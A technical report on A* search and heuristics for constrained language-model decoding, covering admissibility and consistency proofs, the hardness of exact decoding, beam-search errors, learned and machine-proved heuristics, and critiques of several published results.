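Here g(n) is the cost of reaching n, and the heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining cost from n to a goal. On a road map, h could be the straight-line distance to the destination, because no road can be shorter. In constrained decoding, n is a prefix, g(n) is the total cost of its tokens, and the goals are the finished permitted outputs.

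With h equal to zero everywhere, A* handles the example as follows:

1. It takes the empty prefix off the list and adds x at 0.511 and y at 0.916.
2. It takes x and adds the finished output that starts with x, at 2.813.
3. It takes y and adds the finished output that starts with y, at 1.022.
4. It takes the finished output at 1.022 and returns it.

A* stops only when a finished output has the lowest value on the list, so it continues past step 2, where it first creates a finished output.

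With a better heuristic, A* searches less. If h gave the exact remaining costs, f would be 2.813 for x and 1.022 for y, so A* would extend y and never x.

Suppose h is zero everywhere except at y, where it is 2.5 instead of the true 0.105. Then f(y) is 3.416. A* takes x first, and the finished output from x, whose f is 2.813, comes off the list before y does. A* returns the output of probability 0.06, as greedy decoding did.

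### Why the first finished output is the best

Let h*(n) be the true remaining cost, meaning the cost of the cheapest way to complete the prefix n into a permitted output. If no permitted output is reachable, h*(n) is infinite. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, give the usual modern definitions of three properties that a heuristic may have:

- It is admissible if h(n) ≤ h*(n) for every n, so it never overestimates.
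- It is goal-aware if h(n) = 0 whenever n is a goal.
- It is consistent if h(n) ≤ c + h(n′) whenever a step of cost c leads from n to n′, so the estimate never falls by more than the step costs.

Hart and colleagues prove that if h is admissible, the first finished output that A* removes from the list has the lowest cost. For a tree of prefixes, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose A* is about to remove a finished output of cost C, although another output has a lower cost, C*. Some prefix n′ of the lower-cost output must still be on the list, because whenever A* removes one of that output's prefixes, it adds the next. The cost of n′ so far plus its true remaining cost is at most C*. Since h never overestimates the remaining cost, f(n′) is also at most C*. But the finished output has f equal to C, which is greater than C*, so A* would have removed n′ first.

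The proof requires every prefix of the better output to pass the mask. Exact and permissive monitors let all of these prefixes through, but a strict monitor may remove one, and then A* finds only the most probable output that the monitor leaves reachable.

The same argument shows that if h is never more than ε too high, the negative log-probability of the returned output is at most ε above that of the best output. In the example, h(y) was 2.395 too high, and the returned output's negative log-probability was 1.792 above the best, which made it one-sixth as probable. The search would have returned the best output for any h(y) below 1.897. An inadmissible heuristic can therefore still lead to the best output, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

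Hart and colleagues' proof that A* always finishes also assumes that every step costs at least some fixed positive amount, but a token's cost can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a model gives a space the probability 3/4, then another space 8/9, then 15/16, and so on. However many spaces it writes, their joint probability stays above 1/2 and their total cost below 0.693. With h equal to zero, A* would keep adding spaces forever and never return a finished output of probability 0.2, which costs 1.609. A token budget prevents this by making the number of prefixes finite.

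### Checking a heuristic one step at a time

Proving admissibility directly is difficult because h* depends on every possible continuation. Consistency is easier to check because it concerns one step at a time, and together with goal-awareness it implies admissibility. Suppose the cheapest way to finish n takes three tokens with costs c₁, c₂ and c₃, passing through n₁ and n₂ to the finished output n₃. Applying consistency three times gives

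h(n) ≤ c₁ + h(n₁) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + h(n₂) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + h(n₃) = c₁ + c₂ + c₃

The last step uses goal-awareness, which makes h(n₃) zero. The right-hand side is the true remaining cost, so h(n) doesn't overestimate it, and the same argument works for any number of tokens. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this, because a heuristic that equals 5 everywhere is consistent, since it never falls, but overestimates at every finished output, where the remaining cost is zero.

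Pereira and colleagues used this method to produce machine-checked proofs for planning problems, where a program looks for the shortest sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In one problem, a lift has to deliver passengers. Each waiting passenger still has to board and leave, and each passenger aboard still has to leave. The heuristic adds up these actions and the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. No action reduces this total by more than one, and every action adds one to the length of the sequence, so the heuristic is consistent.

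An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the heuristics and their proofs for all 13 types of problem in the study, and the proof checker Lean verified the proofs. The planner solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner without such proofs. Unlike the checked theorems about AGDecode, these proofs cover the heuristic code that the planner runs, but they rely on an unverified compiler and input parser.

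### Graphs and trees

Consistency is useful in its own right on a road map because several routes can lead to the same town. Suppose town M is 3 from the start by the direct road but only 2 through town A, which is 1 from both the start and M. The goal is 3 beyond M, so the shortest route has length 5. Let h be 4 at A, which is the exact remaining distance, and 0 at M, so both values are admissible. A* takes M first, by the direct road, and adds the goal at distance 6. It finds the shorter route to M only when it later takes A.

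Hart and colleagues' algorithm then puts M back on the list and finds the route that costs 5. A faster program that never revisits a town would return the route that costs 6. With a consistent heuristic, A* never needs to revisit a town, because it has already found the cheapest way there by the time it takes the town off the list. In the example, h isn't consistent because it falls by 4 on a road that costs 1. Hart and colleagues also prove that, with a consistent heuristic, no algorithm with the same information and guarantee examines fewer towns, except because of ties.

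Prefixes form a tree, since each can be reached only by writing its tokens in order. A* therefore never has to revisit a prefix, and an admissible heuristic is enough for it to find the most probable permitted output. Consistency then only ensures that f never falls as a text grows. A decoder can enforce this by raising a prefix's estimate to the previous prefix's estimate minus the cost of the new token, whenever the estimate is lower than that. The heuristic remains admissible after this change.

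A decoder can save work by merging prefixes, such as all those that put the rule's automaton in the same state. The tree then becomes a graph. Merging is safe only if the model gives the merged prefixes the same probabilities for everything that follows. Language models generally don't, because their predictions depend on the whole text so far.

### The best output and a permitted output

When h(y) was 2.5, A* returned a worse output, but still a permitted one. The heuristic only affects which permitted output comes first, because the mask or the final check rules out forbidden outputs. In Nagy and colleagues' general algorithm, the heuristic affects only the order in which sequences come off the worklist, and their soundness lemma holds for any order.

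*Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) makes the same separation in a system that corrects broken programs. A grammar and a limit on the number of edits define a finite set of possible repairs, and a language model sets the order in which prefixes are tried. The model can't add repairs to the set, and if the search runs to the end, it finds the same repairs whichever model is used.

This independence also holds for some samplers. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) describes a method that multiplies each token's probability by an estimate of the completion probability. At the last token, the estimate becomes an exact yes-or-no test of the rule, so inaccurate earlier estimates can't lead to a forbidden output. The proof assumes that at least one token has a positive weight at every step.

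That assumption can fail when an estimate is wrongly zero. The equivalent mistake in A* is a wrongly infinite heuristic value, because A* normally discards any prefix whose estimated remaining cost is infinite. If the only permitted output starts with y and h(y) is infinite, A* discards y and returns nothing. An admissible heuristic avoids this mistake because it can be infinite only at dead ends, which are prefixes that can't be completed into a permitted output.

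A mask can be written as a heuristic that is infinite at every prefix the monitor rejects and zero elsewhere. This heuristic is admissible if the monitor is exact or permissive, but not if it is strict, because a strict monitor rejects some prefixes that could still be completed into a permitted output.

Discarding real dead ends can save a lot of work. In one of Pereira and colleagues' problems, a worker has to collect enough spanners before reaching a gate, and can't go back for more. Their heuristic detects when too few spanners are left, and the planner solved 72 of 90 tasks, while each rival solved 30. But if the planner finds no plan, the proofs don't guarantee that none exists.

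Overestimates also matter for safety when the search minimises a measure of harm. Suppose an agent has two permitted plans for freeing disk space, and A* minimises the number of files deleted. The first plan deletes one file now and one later, while the second deletes none now and nine later. If the heuristic predicts ten further deletions for the first plan and none for the second, A* chooses the plan that deletes nine files. A separate rule against deleting more than five would have blocked that plan. A limit that must never be exceeded should therefore be set as a rule, which a bad estimate can't override.

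### Lower bounds for A*, upper bounds for budgets

A* needs an estimate of what remains that is never too high, while the token-budget guarantee needs one that is never too low. Suppose each token adds 1 to the total that A* minimizes, so A* searches for the shortest permitted output. After `(((`, which needs three more tokens, an estimate of 1 is admissible for A*, but a budget check can't rely on it. An estimate of 5 would be safe for the budget check but could make A* return a longer output than necessary.

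| Use of the estimate | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best output with A* | The search may take longer | The output may not be the best |
| Staying within a token budget | The decoder may reach a dead end | The decoder may reject a prefix that would have fitted |

The easiest upper bound on the length of the shortest completion is the length of one the decoder already has. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) uses this bound in a decoder that, like those described earlier, always keeps one completion that fits the budget.

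A lower bound on the number of tokens needed to complete a prefix can prove that no valid completion fits the budget. For example, none fits if at least four more tokens are needed and only three are left. If the lower bound is 4 and the upper bound is 6, the bounds don't determine whether a completion fits in four or five tokens. The exact distance, which is the minimum number of tokens needed, always does. The engine in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* uses this distance, so it can report before it writes anything that no valid output fits the budget.

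In ordinary decoding, A* estimates the probability of the remaining tokens, while the budget check counts how many tokens are needed to finish. Three closing brackets take only three tokens, but a model may assign them an extremely low probability in the middle of a sentence. A search with a token budget therefore needs both estimates, the first to order the prefixes and the second to discard those that can't finish within the budget.

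### Why exact search is rarely possible

Pachet and Roy prove that finding the most probable output is NP-hard by building a model around a logic puzzle. The puzzle, known as satisfiability, asks whether a formula with m true-or-false variables can be made true. Their model works as follows:

1. It writes m random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, which stand for the values of the variables.
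2. If these values make the formula true, it ends the text, which then has probability 1/2ᵐ.
3. If not, it writes one of two extra symbols, each with probability 1/2, before ending. The text then has half that probability.

If the formula can be made true, the most probable output contains values that make it true. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, because the model only has to check the formula for the given values, but a fast method for finding the most probable output would also find such values for every formula that has them. The problem remains hard even if a rule fixes the length of the output or limits which tokens may appear at each position.

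A* can't avoid this difficulty. With h = 0, it would have to extend nearly every combination of bits before returning an output, and 50 variables have about 10¹⁵ combinations. A perfect heuristic would eliminate this work, but computing it would require solving the puzzle.

*On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) proves another limit for decoders that can only query the model for next-token probabilities. If all tokens are equally likely, a decoder has to query essentially every prefix to guarantee finding the best output, since a better one could follow any prefix it skipped.

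Models are usually much more confident than that, which makes exact search feasible for short, predictable outputs, though not for long, varied ones. With h equal to zero, A* extends only prefixes that are at least as probable as the best output. The probabilities of all prefixes of a given length sum to at most 1, so if the best output has probability P, there are at most 1/P such prefixes at each length. If P is 0.36, the limit is two. For a 100-token output, the limit is about 38,000 if each token has probability 0.9, and about 10³⁰ if each has probability 0.5.

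*Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (2022) presents a system that can list the token sequences matching a developer's regular expression, from most to least probable. According to *Replicating ReLM Results* (2025), ReLM uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with the heuristic h set to zero. ReLM can also limit the choice at each step to the k most probable tokens. The first result is then the most probable only among matching sequences that stay within those k tokens at every step.

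### What beam search gives up

Beam search reduces computation, but it can't guarantee finding the most probable permitted output because it may discard the start of that output. Collura and colleagues aim to find the most probable permitted output within the budget, but SWYB uses beam search, so they can prove only that it returns a permitted output.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) measured how often beam search misses the most probable translation. To find that translation, they first ran beam search to get one complete translation, then explored the alternatives and discarded every prefix whose probability had fallen below that of the best translation so far. This is safe because adding tokens can only lower the probability. On 2,169 sentences translated from English into German, a beam of 10 missed the most probable translation for 57.7%. A beam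 of 100 took ten times as long and still missed it for 53.6%.

A bound computed only for the prefixes left in the beam doesn't guarantee that the decoder finds the most probable permitted output. *Certified Adaptive List Decoding for Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) uses such a bound to stop a beam search early, and notes that it doesn't apply to discarded branches. The result may be the best that the beam can still reach, but a discarded branch might have led to a better one.

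Adding an admissible heuristic to beam search can make the result worse. Suppose the beam keeps only one of two prefixes: p, with cost 0.5 and true remaining cost 0.6, and q, with cost 0.7 and true remaining cost 2. Without a heuristic, the beam keeps p and returns an output of cost 1.1. With a heuristic that is exact for p and zero for q, f is 1.1 for p and 0.7 for q, so the beam keeps q and returns an output of cost 2.7. A* without a beam would have kept p on the list and come back to it. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *Best-First Beam Search*, note this problem and limit their guarantee to searches without a heuristic.

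Beam search is guaranteed to return the same outputs with less work if it extends the highest-scoring prefix first instead of going through the lengths in order. For a beam of 500 on a German-to-English task, this reduced the average number of calls to the model from 9,770 to 1,168 per sentence. Like ordinary beam search, the faster method can still miss the most probable output.

### When the most probable output is a poor one

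Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search found that the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search scored 2.1 on a standard 100-point scale for similarity to a human translation, while beam search with a beam of 10 scored 30.3 because it failed to find the most probable translations.

Requiring a minimum length of a quarter of the original sentence removed the empty translations, but many of their replacements were only slightly longer than the minimum. Every additional token lowers the probability, so short outputs have an advantage that the model doesn't always correct for. When exact search had to match the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9 on an easier subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for beam search.

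How often the most probable output is defective depends on the task. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied models that produce grammatical forms of single words. The most probable answer was almost never empty, and greedy search often found it. Yoshida and Goyal (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used exact search on versions of LLaMA-7B, a larger general-purpose model, and found that some of their most probable outputs were still defective. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the most probable output was more often empty for open-ended requests, but non-empty ones from a model trained to follow instructions were usually good.

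Exact search is therefore useful in constrained decoding only if the rule excludes trivial answers. If a schema permits an empty list, a better search may return the empty list more often.

### Where exact search works

Exact search works best when a model's probabilities have a structure that yields a good lower bound. Diffusion language models are one example, because they predict the tokens of a block independently. *DINGO* (2025) finds the most probable block that satisfies a regular expression by recording the most probable way to reach each state of the expression's automaton at each position. As Dang and Ermon explain, the result is optimal for these independent predictions, but the full text may not be the most probable once the model has filled in every block.

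Lee, Lewis and Zettlemoyer (2016), in *Global Neural CCG Parsing with Optimality Guarantees*, designed a model specifically for A* search. Their parser finds the grammatical structure of a sentence. A simple model scores a grammatical label for each word separately, which makes it easy to compute the best possible score for the words not yet included. That score is an admissible heuristic. A neural network adds a second score that takes the whole structure into account. The formula for this second score never gives a positive value, so it cannot raise a structure's total score, and the heuristic remains admissible however the network is trained.

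Training also penalised the network whenever the search would have explored a wrong structure first. The parser found the best structure for 99.9% of test sentences and explored only 190 partial structures on average. For the rest, it reached a limit on computation and fell back on the simple model. Lee and colleagues also compared ways of searching with the same model on development data:

| Search method | Accuracy (F1) | Sentences parsed without the fallback | Time relative to A* |
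|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 88.4 | 99.8% | 1 |
| Same search without the heuristic | 87.5 | 6.7% | 293 |
| Beam of 2 | 88.2 | 94.0% | 2.0 |
| Beam of 4 | 88.3 | 99.2% | 6.7 |
| Beam of 8 | 88.2 | 98.1% | 26.3 |

Without the heuristic, the search rarely finished. With it, exact search was both faster and more accurate than the beams.

Some models make the problem harder because several hidden paths produce the same answer, and their probabilities must be added. In *Exact Decoding on Latent Variable Conditional Models is NP-Hard*, Sun (2014) studied models that label each word of a sentence using hidden subcategories. His method uses A* to list the hidden paths from most to least probable, and computes the total probability of each new path's labelling. If one labelling has a total of 0.5 and another 0.3, the rest share only 0.2, so none can be more probable than the first and the search can stop.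 Although the problem is NP-hard in general, Sun reports that trained models usually concentrate their probability on a few labellings, which makes the method practical.

Language models have a similar complication, because different token sequences can spell the same text. Suppose one text has two tokenizations with probabilities 0.25 and 0.2, and another has a single tokenization with probability 0.3. The first text is more probable, at 0.45, but A* over token sequences returns the second.

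Gorman and Allauzen (2022), in *A\*, shortest string decoding for non-idempotent semirings*, solve the corresponding problem for weighted automata, which speech recognisers use to store many possible transcriptions compactly. For each state, they add up the probabilities of all ways to finish and use the negative logarithm of the total as the heuristic. If three different transcriptions can still follow, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 0.6 and the heuristic is 0.511, while the negative logarithm for the most probable ending alone is 1.204. A total is never smaller than any of its parts, so the heuristic never overestimates, and a similar argument shows that it is consistent. Gorman and Allauzen tested the method on 700 sets of transcriptions from Google Voice Search, and it scaled well to large automata because it builds only the states the search visits.

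The same heuristic is valid for a language model. The completion probability is the total probability of all permitted endings, so its negative logarithm never exceeds that of the best ending's probability. In the example, the completion probability is 0.1 after x and 0.9 after y. These are also the probabilities of the best endings, so the heuristic is exact and leads A* directly to the better output. For a weighted automaton without loops, one backward pass computes these totals. For a general language model, Pachet and Roy's result on exact sampling implies that computing them is #P-hard, so practical systems must estimate them, often with a trained model whose estimates may be too high.

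## Heuristics that are learned rather than proved

A decoder for ordinary text has no formula for the cost of the tokens it has yet to write, so it must estimate it. Some decoders use the language model to generate a few tokens ahead and base the estimate on their probabilities. Others use a second model trained to score unfinished outputs. Both kinds of estimate can be too high, in which case A* is no longer guaranteed to find the most probable output, but soundness isn't affected.

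### Looking a few tokens ahead

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, built a decoder of the first kind and tested it mainly on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its rules list words or phrases that the output must contain or avoid. The decoder runs a beam search and ranks each prefix by this score:

log P(prefix) + λ₁ × progress + λ₂ × log P(phrase ahead)

The first term is the usual beam-search score. The second rewards a prefix that has started on a required phrase. After "The boy climbs an apple", for example, progress on the phrase "apple tree" is one half. For the third term, the model generates a few more tokens, and the decoder finds the position among them where a missing phrase would be most probable. The user sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

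In one example from the paper, the output must contain "snow", and the model is choosing between "summer" and "winter". Suppose "summer" has probability 0.4 and "winter" 0.2, and the highest probability of "snow" in the next few tokens is 0.01 after "summer" and 0.3 after "winter". With λ₂ equal to 1, the decoder compares 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 with 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and ranks "winter" higher. Ordinary beam search would rank "summer" higher.

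The table compares the decoder with its predecessor, NeuroLogic, which used only the first two terms. It gives the average share of required words or facts that appeared in the output:

| Task | Without lookahead | With greedy lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given words (GPT-2, no extra training) | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Translations with required terms | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| Descriptions of data tables | 97.6% | 100.0% |
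| Questions from given keywords | 90.6% | 100.0% |

On the first task, human judges also preferred the new sentences, rating them 2.70 out of 3 overall, compared with 2.50. But some outputs still lacked a required word, because the method heavily penalizes such outputs instead of ruling them out. ABS, the later method that checks whether the missing words still fit in the token budget, does rule them out.

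The name refers to A*, but the decoder drops two of the conditions behind A*'s guarantee. First, its estimate isn't admissible. For tasks without required words, Lu and colleagues use the log-probability of the lookahead, usually a single greedy continuation. In the first example in this report, greedy decoding found a text with probability 0.30 when the best had 0.36, so a greedy lookahead from the start would overestimate the remaining cost as 1.204 instead of 1.022. With required words, the estimate adds a weighted fraction to weighted log-probabilities and counts only one of the missing phrases, so it isn't a cost in the sense of the theorem.

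Second, the decoder uses beam search, which discards prefixes, so even an admissible estimate wouldn't guarantee the best output. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* notes that its search can lose possible repairs unless the beam is as wide as the whole set of repairs, which amounts to exhaustive search.

Looking further ahead along enough continuations would, in principle, make the estimate exact. But Lu and colleagues found that greedy lookahead improved results up to about five to seven tokens and then made them worse, probably because a single continuation predicts distant tokens poorly.

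### Scoring partial solutions with a trained model

*A\*-Decoding* (Chatziveroglou, 2025) uses the second kind of estimate for mathematics problems. It searches over reasoning steps instead of tokens. A process reward model, which is trained to judge unfinished solutions, gives each one a reward r between 0 and 1. The heuristic is h = 1 − r, so a promising solution has a low h.

From each unfinished solution, the language model samples 16 possible next steps. The search scores them, puts them on its list and continues from the one with the lowest f. To limit the work, it keeps at most five solutions at each depth, in order of arrival, and discards the rest whatever their scores. The results on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, were as follows:

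| Method | Llama-3.2-1B correct | Tokens per problem | Qwen3-1.7B correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.6% | 583 | 68.2% | 617 |
| Best of 64 attempts | 51.4% | 30,783 | 85.2% | 38,558 |
| Particle filtering | 64.0% | 38,856 | 79.8% | 30,994 |
| A*-Decoding | 64.4% | 35,365 | 83.0% | 28,307 |

Particle filtering develops many solutions in parallel and repeatedly copies those with high rewards. With A*-Decoding, the small Llama model nearly matched one 70 times its size, which scored 65.2% in a single attempt. The paper's text also claims that Qwen3-1.7B outperformed OpenAI's o1, but its table gives o1 88.2%. For Qwen3-1.7B, choosing the best of 64 complete attempts was more accurate than A*-Decoding but used a third more tokens.

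These gains are useful, but they depend on the reward model. When Chatziveroglou replaced the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a different one with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell at every token budget, and sampling more steps didn't restore it.

### A consistency condition that cannot fail

Chatziveroglou gives up strict admissibility but argues that the heuristic is consistent, so that h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) for every step of cost c from s to s′. In A*-Decoding, the cost of a step is itself defined through the heuristic:

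c = max(0, h(s) − h(s′))

If h falls during the step, then c equals the size of the fall, so c + h(s′) = h(s). If h stays the same or rises, then c is zero and h(s) is no greater than h(s′). The inequality h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) therefore holds for any h. A reward model that returned random numbers would also pass the test, so passing it is no evidence that the rewards are accurate.

Consistency doesn't make this heuristic admissible either, because a consistent heuristic is only guaranteed to be admissible if it is also goal-aware, meaning that h = 0 for every finished solution. Here, a finished solution with reward 0.7 has h = 0.3.

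The definition has an odd effect on what the search looks for. Adding up the costs along a path and then adding h gives

f = h(start) + the total of all falls in reward along the path

Consider two finished solutions to the same problem:

| Reward at the start and after each step | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The search returns the second solution, although the reward model scores the first much higher. A rise in reward lowers h but raises g by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change, and all solutions whose reward never falls tie for first place.

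"Optimal" here therefore means only that A* finds the path with the smallest total fall in reward, and the sampling and the limit of five per depth mean that even this isn't guaranteed. That path can also lead to a wrong answer, since a reward model can give consistently high scores to a wrong solution.

### How much probability an overestimate can cost

As the previous section showed, if the heuristic h never overestimates by more than d, the returned output's cost is at most d higher than the best output's. (The proof is a textbook exercise on the site aimacode.) When costs are negative log-probabilities, this means the returned output is at least e^(−d) times as probable as the best one. That is 90% as probable if d is 0.1, half if d is 0.69 and a tenth if d is 2.3.

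Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) state the condition more precisely in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**. Only the largest overestimate on the best path matters. For a decoder, this path consists of the prefixes of the best output. The heuristic may be far too high everywhere else, which even helps because it keeps A* away from worse outputs.

A second bound applies when h is at most w times the true remaining cost h* (w = 1.2 allows h to be up to 20% too high). The output A* finds then has a probability of at least the best probability raised to the power w.

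To prove this, let C be the cost of the finished output that A* is about to return and C* the cost of the best one. If the best output isn't the one being returned, some prefix n′ of it is still on the list. Its value is

f(n′) = g(n′) + h(n′) ≤ g(n′) + w h*(n′) ≤ w (g(n′) + h*(n′)) = w C*

The second inequality holds because w is at least 1 and g(n′) isn't negative. A* chose the finished output over n′, so C ≤ f(n′) ≤ w C*. Converting costs back into probabilities gives e^(−C) ≥ (e^(−C*))^w, which is the claim.

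If the best output has probability 0.36, a search whose heuristic is up to 20% too high is still guaranteed to find an output with probability at least 0.29. But the loss grows with the length of the text. If the best output has 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, the guaranteed probability is about an eighth of the best output's. If each token has probability 0.5, it is about a millionth of it.

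Neither bound is always better. In the earlier example with outputs x and y, the heuristic at y was 2.5 when the true remaining cost was 0.105. The first bound guarantees at least 9% of the best probability, and A* returned an output with 17% of it. But 2.5 is nearly 24 times too high, so the second bound guarantees a probability of only about 3 in 100 billion. Proportional bounds are weak near the end of an output because the true remaining cost is close to zero, so even a small absolute error is a large relative error.

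Designers sometimes introduce proportional error on purpose. Weighted A* multiplies an admissible heuristic by a weight W to finish the search sooner, and its solutions cost at most W times the optimum. *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (2019) notes that W is widely believed to be a very loose bound, and gives a method that uses the cost of the solution found to calculate a tighter bound after the search.

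### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually test a learned model by its average error, but both bounds depend on the worst error along one particular path. Suppose a heuristic is exact on 999 of 1,000 test prefixes and 5 too high on the other. Its average error is only 0.005, but if the bad prefix begins the best output, A* may return an output that is less than 1% as probable.

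The search also makes such errors hard to notice. A* extends the prefixes with the lowest f first, so it soon extends a prefix whose remaining cost the heuristic underestimates, which exposes the error. When the heuristic overestimates, the search may finish without ever extending the prefix, and a better output can go unnoticed. A log of the heuristic's errors during ordinary use would therefore miss many of the errors that matter most.

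For each problem, Futuhi and Sturtevant take the largest overestimate along the best path. The mean of these maxima over all problems is an upper bound on the mean excess cost. If that mean is 0.01, at most 1% of problems can have an excess cost of 1 or more, which for a text decoder would mean an output at least 2.7 times less probable than the best one. The bound doesn't identify which problems those are. Measuring the maxima also requires already knowing the best output for each test problem, which is what the search is meant to find.

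Estimating such a mean reliably takes many examples. *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (Sakaue and Oki, 2022) proves a general bound on the gap between the average loss on N training problems and the true average. The bound is proportional to √(n²/N), where n is the number of states in the search. Futuhi and Sturtevant reduce this to √(n/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, for their measure based on the largest overestimate. Halving either bound still takes four times as many training problems.

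Text has so many possible prefixes that n is impractically large. Futuhi and Sturtevant also prove a version for neural networks that replaces n with roughly the number of layers times the number of parameters. A network with 30 layers and a billion parameters would need tens of billions of solved search problems, before counting the constants. That version also assumes that every search step has the same weight, which is true of moves on a Rubik's Cube but not of tokens.

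### Training against overestimates

A model can learn to err on the low side. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks to predict how many moves a Rubik's Cube needs, treating each possible number as a separate class with its own probability. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct number. If that number is 4, the loss is the same whether the network splits its probability equally between 4 and 5 or between 3 and 4. But only an overestimate can make A* miss the shortest solution.

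Their loss gives partial credit for low answers. If the true distance is h* and the network gives distance k the probability pₖ, the main term is

−log Σ (k/h*)^β pₖ, summed over k from 1 to h*

The loss gives no credit for predictions above h*. Predictions below h* get more credit the closer they are to it, and β controls how quickly the credit falls with distance. With β = 1, dividing the probability between 3 and 4 gives a loss of 0.13, while dividing it between 4 and 5 gives 0.69. Adding a small amount of ordinary cross-entropy keeps the predictions close to the true value.

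The training data came from pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified puzzle, such as a cube on which only the eight corners matter. Solving the simplified puzzle never takes more moves than solving the full one, so these distances are admissible heuristics, meaning they never overestimate. The tables are large, and the networks compressed them. The alternative was a smaller table that merges groups of entries and keeps the lowest value in each group, so its values never overestimate either.

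| Table | Heuristic | Average estimate | Share of states overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | Original table | 8.76 | 0 |
| | Smaller table | 6.84 | 0 |
| | Network, usual loss | 8.76 | 0.2% |
| | Network, new loss | 8.76 | 0.00003% |
| 7 edges | Original table | 8.51 | 0 |
| | Smaller table | 6.83 | 0 |
| | Network, usual loss | 8.44 | 1.4% |
| | Network, new loss | 7.45 | 0.002% |

Among admissible heuristics, those with a higher average value guide search better. For the corners, the network trained with the new loss had the same average value as the original table at about 1/23 of the size. A search using the network generated fewer than half as many states as one using the smaller table.

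The paper's conclusion gives an overestimation rate below one in a million, but the results for individual tables go up to 90 in a million. Even for the corners, which the paper describes as fully admissible, the stated rate implies overestimates for about 26 states out of 88 million. For this puzzle, a computer can easily compare every prediction with the table and store the few exceptions separately, which would make the heuristic truly admissible. Nobody can do that for text, because there is no table of true remaining costs to compare with.

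### Subtracting a safety margin

Another approach measures how far a trained heuristic overestimates on test data and subtracts that amount from every prediction. The corrected heuristic is admissible if the amount subtracted is at least as large as the worst overestimate anywhere. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (Sahay, 2026) combines this correction with a training loss that penalises overestimates 100 times as heavily as underestimates, and with training targets that are slightly too low.

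The method needs no table of exact distances. Sahay scrambled each puzzle with a known number of random moves, 10,000 times in all, and recorded the largest amount by which a prediction exceeded the number of moves. The resulting margin is too small, because a puzzle may have a shorter solution than undoing the scramble. The paper gives this same fact as its reason for calling the margin conservative. Suppose a scramble of six moves partly cancels itself and leaves the puzzle two moves from solved. A prediction of 5 is three too high, but the method records no overestimate because 5 is below 6.

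Sahay compared the heuristics on three puzzles:

| Puzzle | Heuristic | Solved | Average states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights Out, 3×3 | Simple formula | 100% | 495.5 |
| | Network before the margin | 100% | 329.3 |
| | Network after the margin | 100% | 329.3 |
| 8-puzzle | Simple formula | 100% | 17.5 |
| | Network before the margin | 100% | 13.6 |
| | Network after the margin | 100% | 13.8 |
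| 2×2 Rubik's Cube | None (h = 0) | 2% | 735.0 |
| | Network before the margin | 58% | 212.3 |
| | Network after the margin | 58% | 212.3 |

The margin changed nothing on two of the puzzles because the asymmetric training had already removed every overestimate that the tests could detect. On the 8-puzzle, a network trained with an ordinary loss overestimated the distance to the goal for 34% of the test states. For the Rubik's Cube, however, the test compared predictions with the number of scrambling moves, which can exceed the true distance, so it could miss the same overestimates as the margin.

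The best evidence comes from Lights Out, a game of switching off lights on a grid. The 3×3 version has only 512 positions, and Sahay checked them all against exact distances. The asymmetric network never overestimated the distance. The ordinary network overestimated it on 13.5% of positions, although it had never done so in the test on 10,000 random scrambles. That many scrambles should have covered most of the 512 positions, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless they come from different training runs.

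On larger problems, only a sample of states can be tested. If 10,000 independent test states show no overestimates, the true rate is probably below 0.03%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A search that evaluates a million states could still produce 300 overestimates at that rate. Also, the states a search reaches aren't a random sample like the test states.

A text decoder would also have the scrambling problem. Any known completion gives an upper limit on the true remaining cost, just as the scramble does. A prediction above that limit is certainly too high, but one below it may still be too high.

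### Letting a language model write the proof

Pereira and colleagues point out that testing on examples can't establish admissibility, which has to hold in every state of every task. Their planner, LeanPlan, replaces the learned numbers with a program and a proof. The previous section described one of its heuristics, which counts the actions a lift still has to take. LeanPlan obtains such heuristics in four stages:

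1. A fixed program translates a planning domain, such as moving passengers by lift, into the language of the proof checker Lean.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, writes a heuristic and a proof that it is goal-aware and consistent. It also writes checks for any facts that the proof takes for granted, such as that no block has two others directly on top of it.
3. The agent runs the planner on training tasks and revises its work.
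4. A separate program rebuilds everything and rejects proofs that skip steps or add axioms. It accepts the heuristic only if the planner solves at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and explores fewer states on the tasks that both solve.

The language model need not be more reliable than any other, because Lean checks whether the proof is correct. Admissibility alone is easy to achieve, since a heuristic that always returns zero is admissible. The fourth stage makes sure that the heuristic is also useful.

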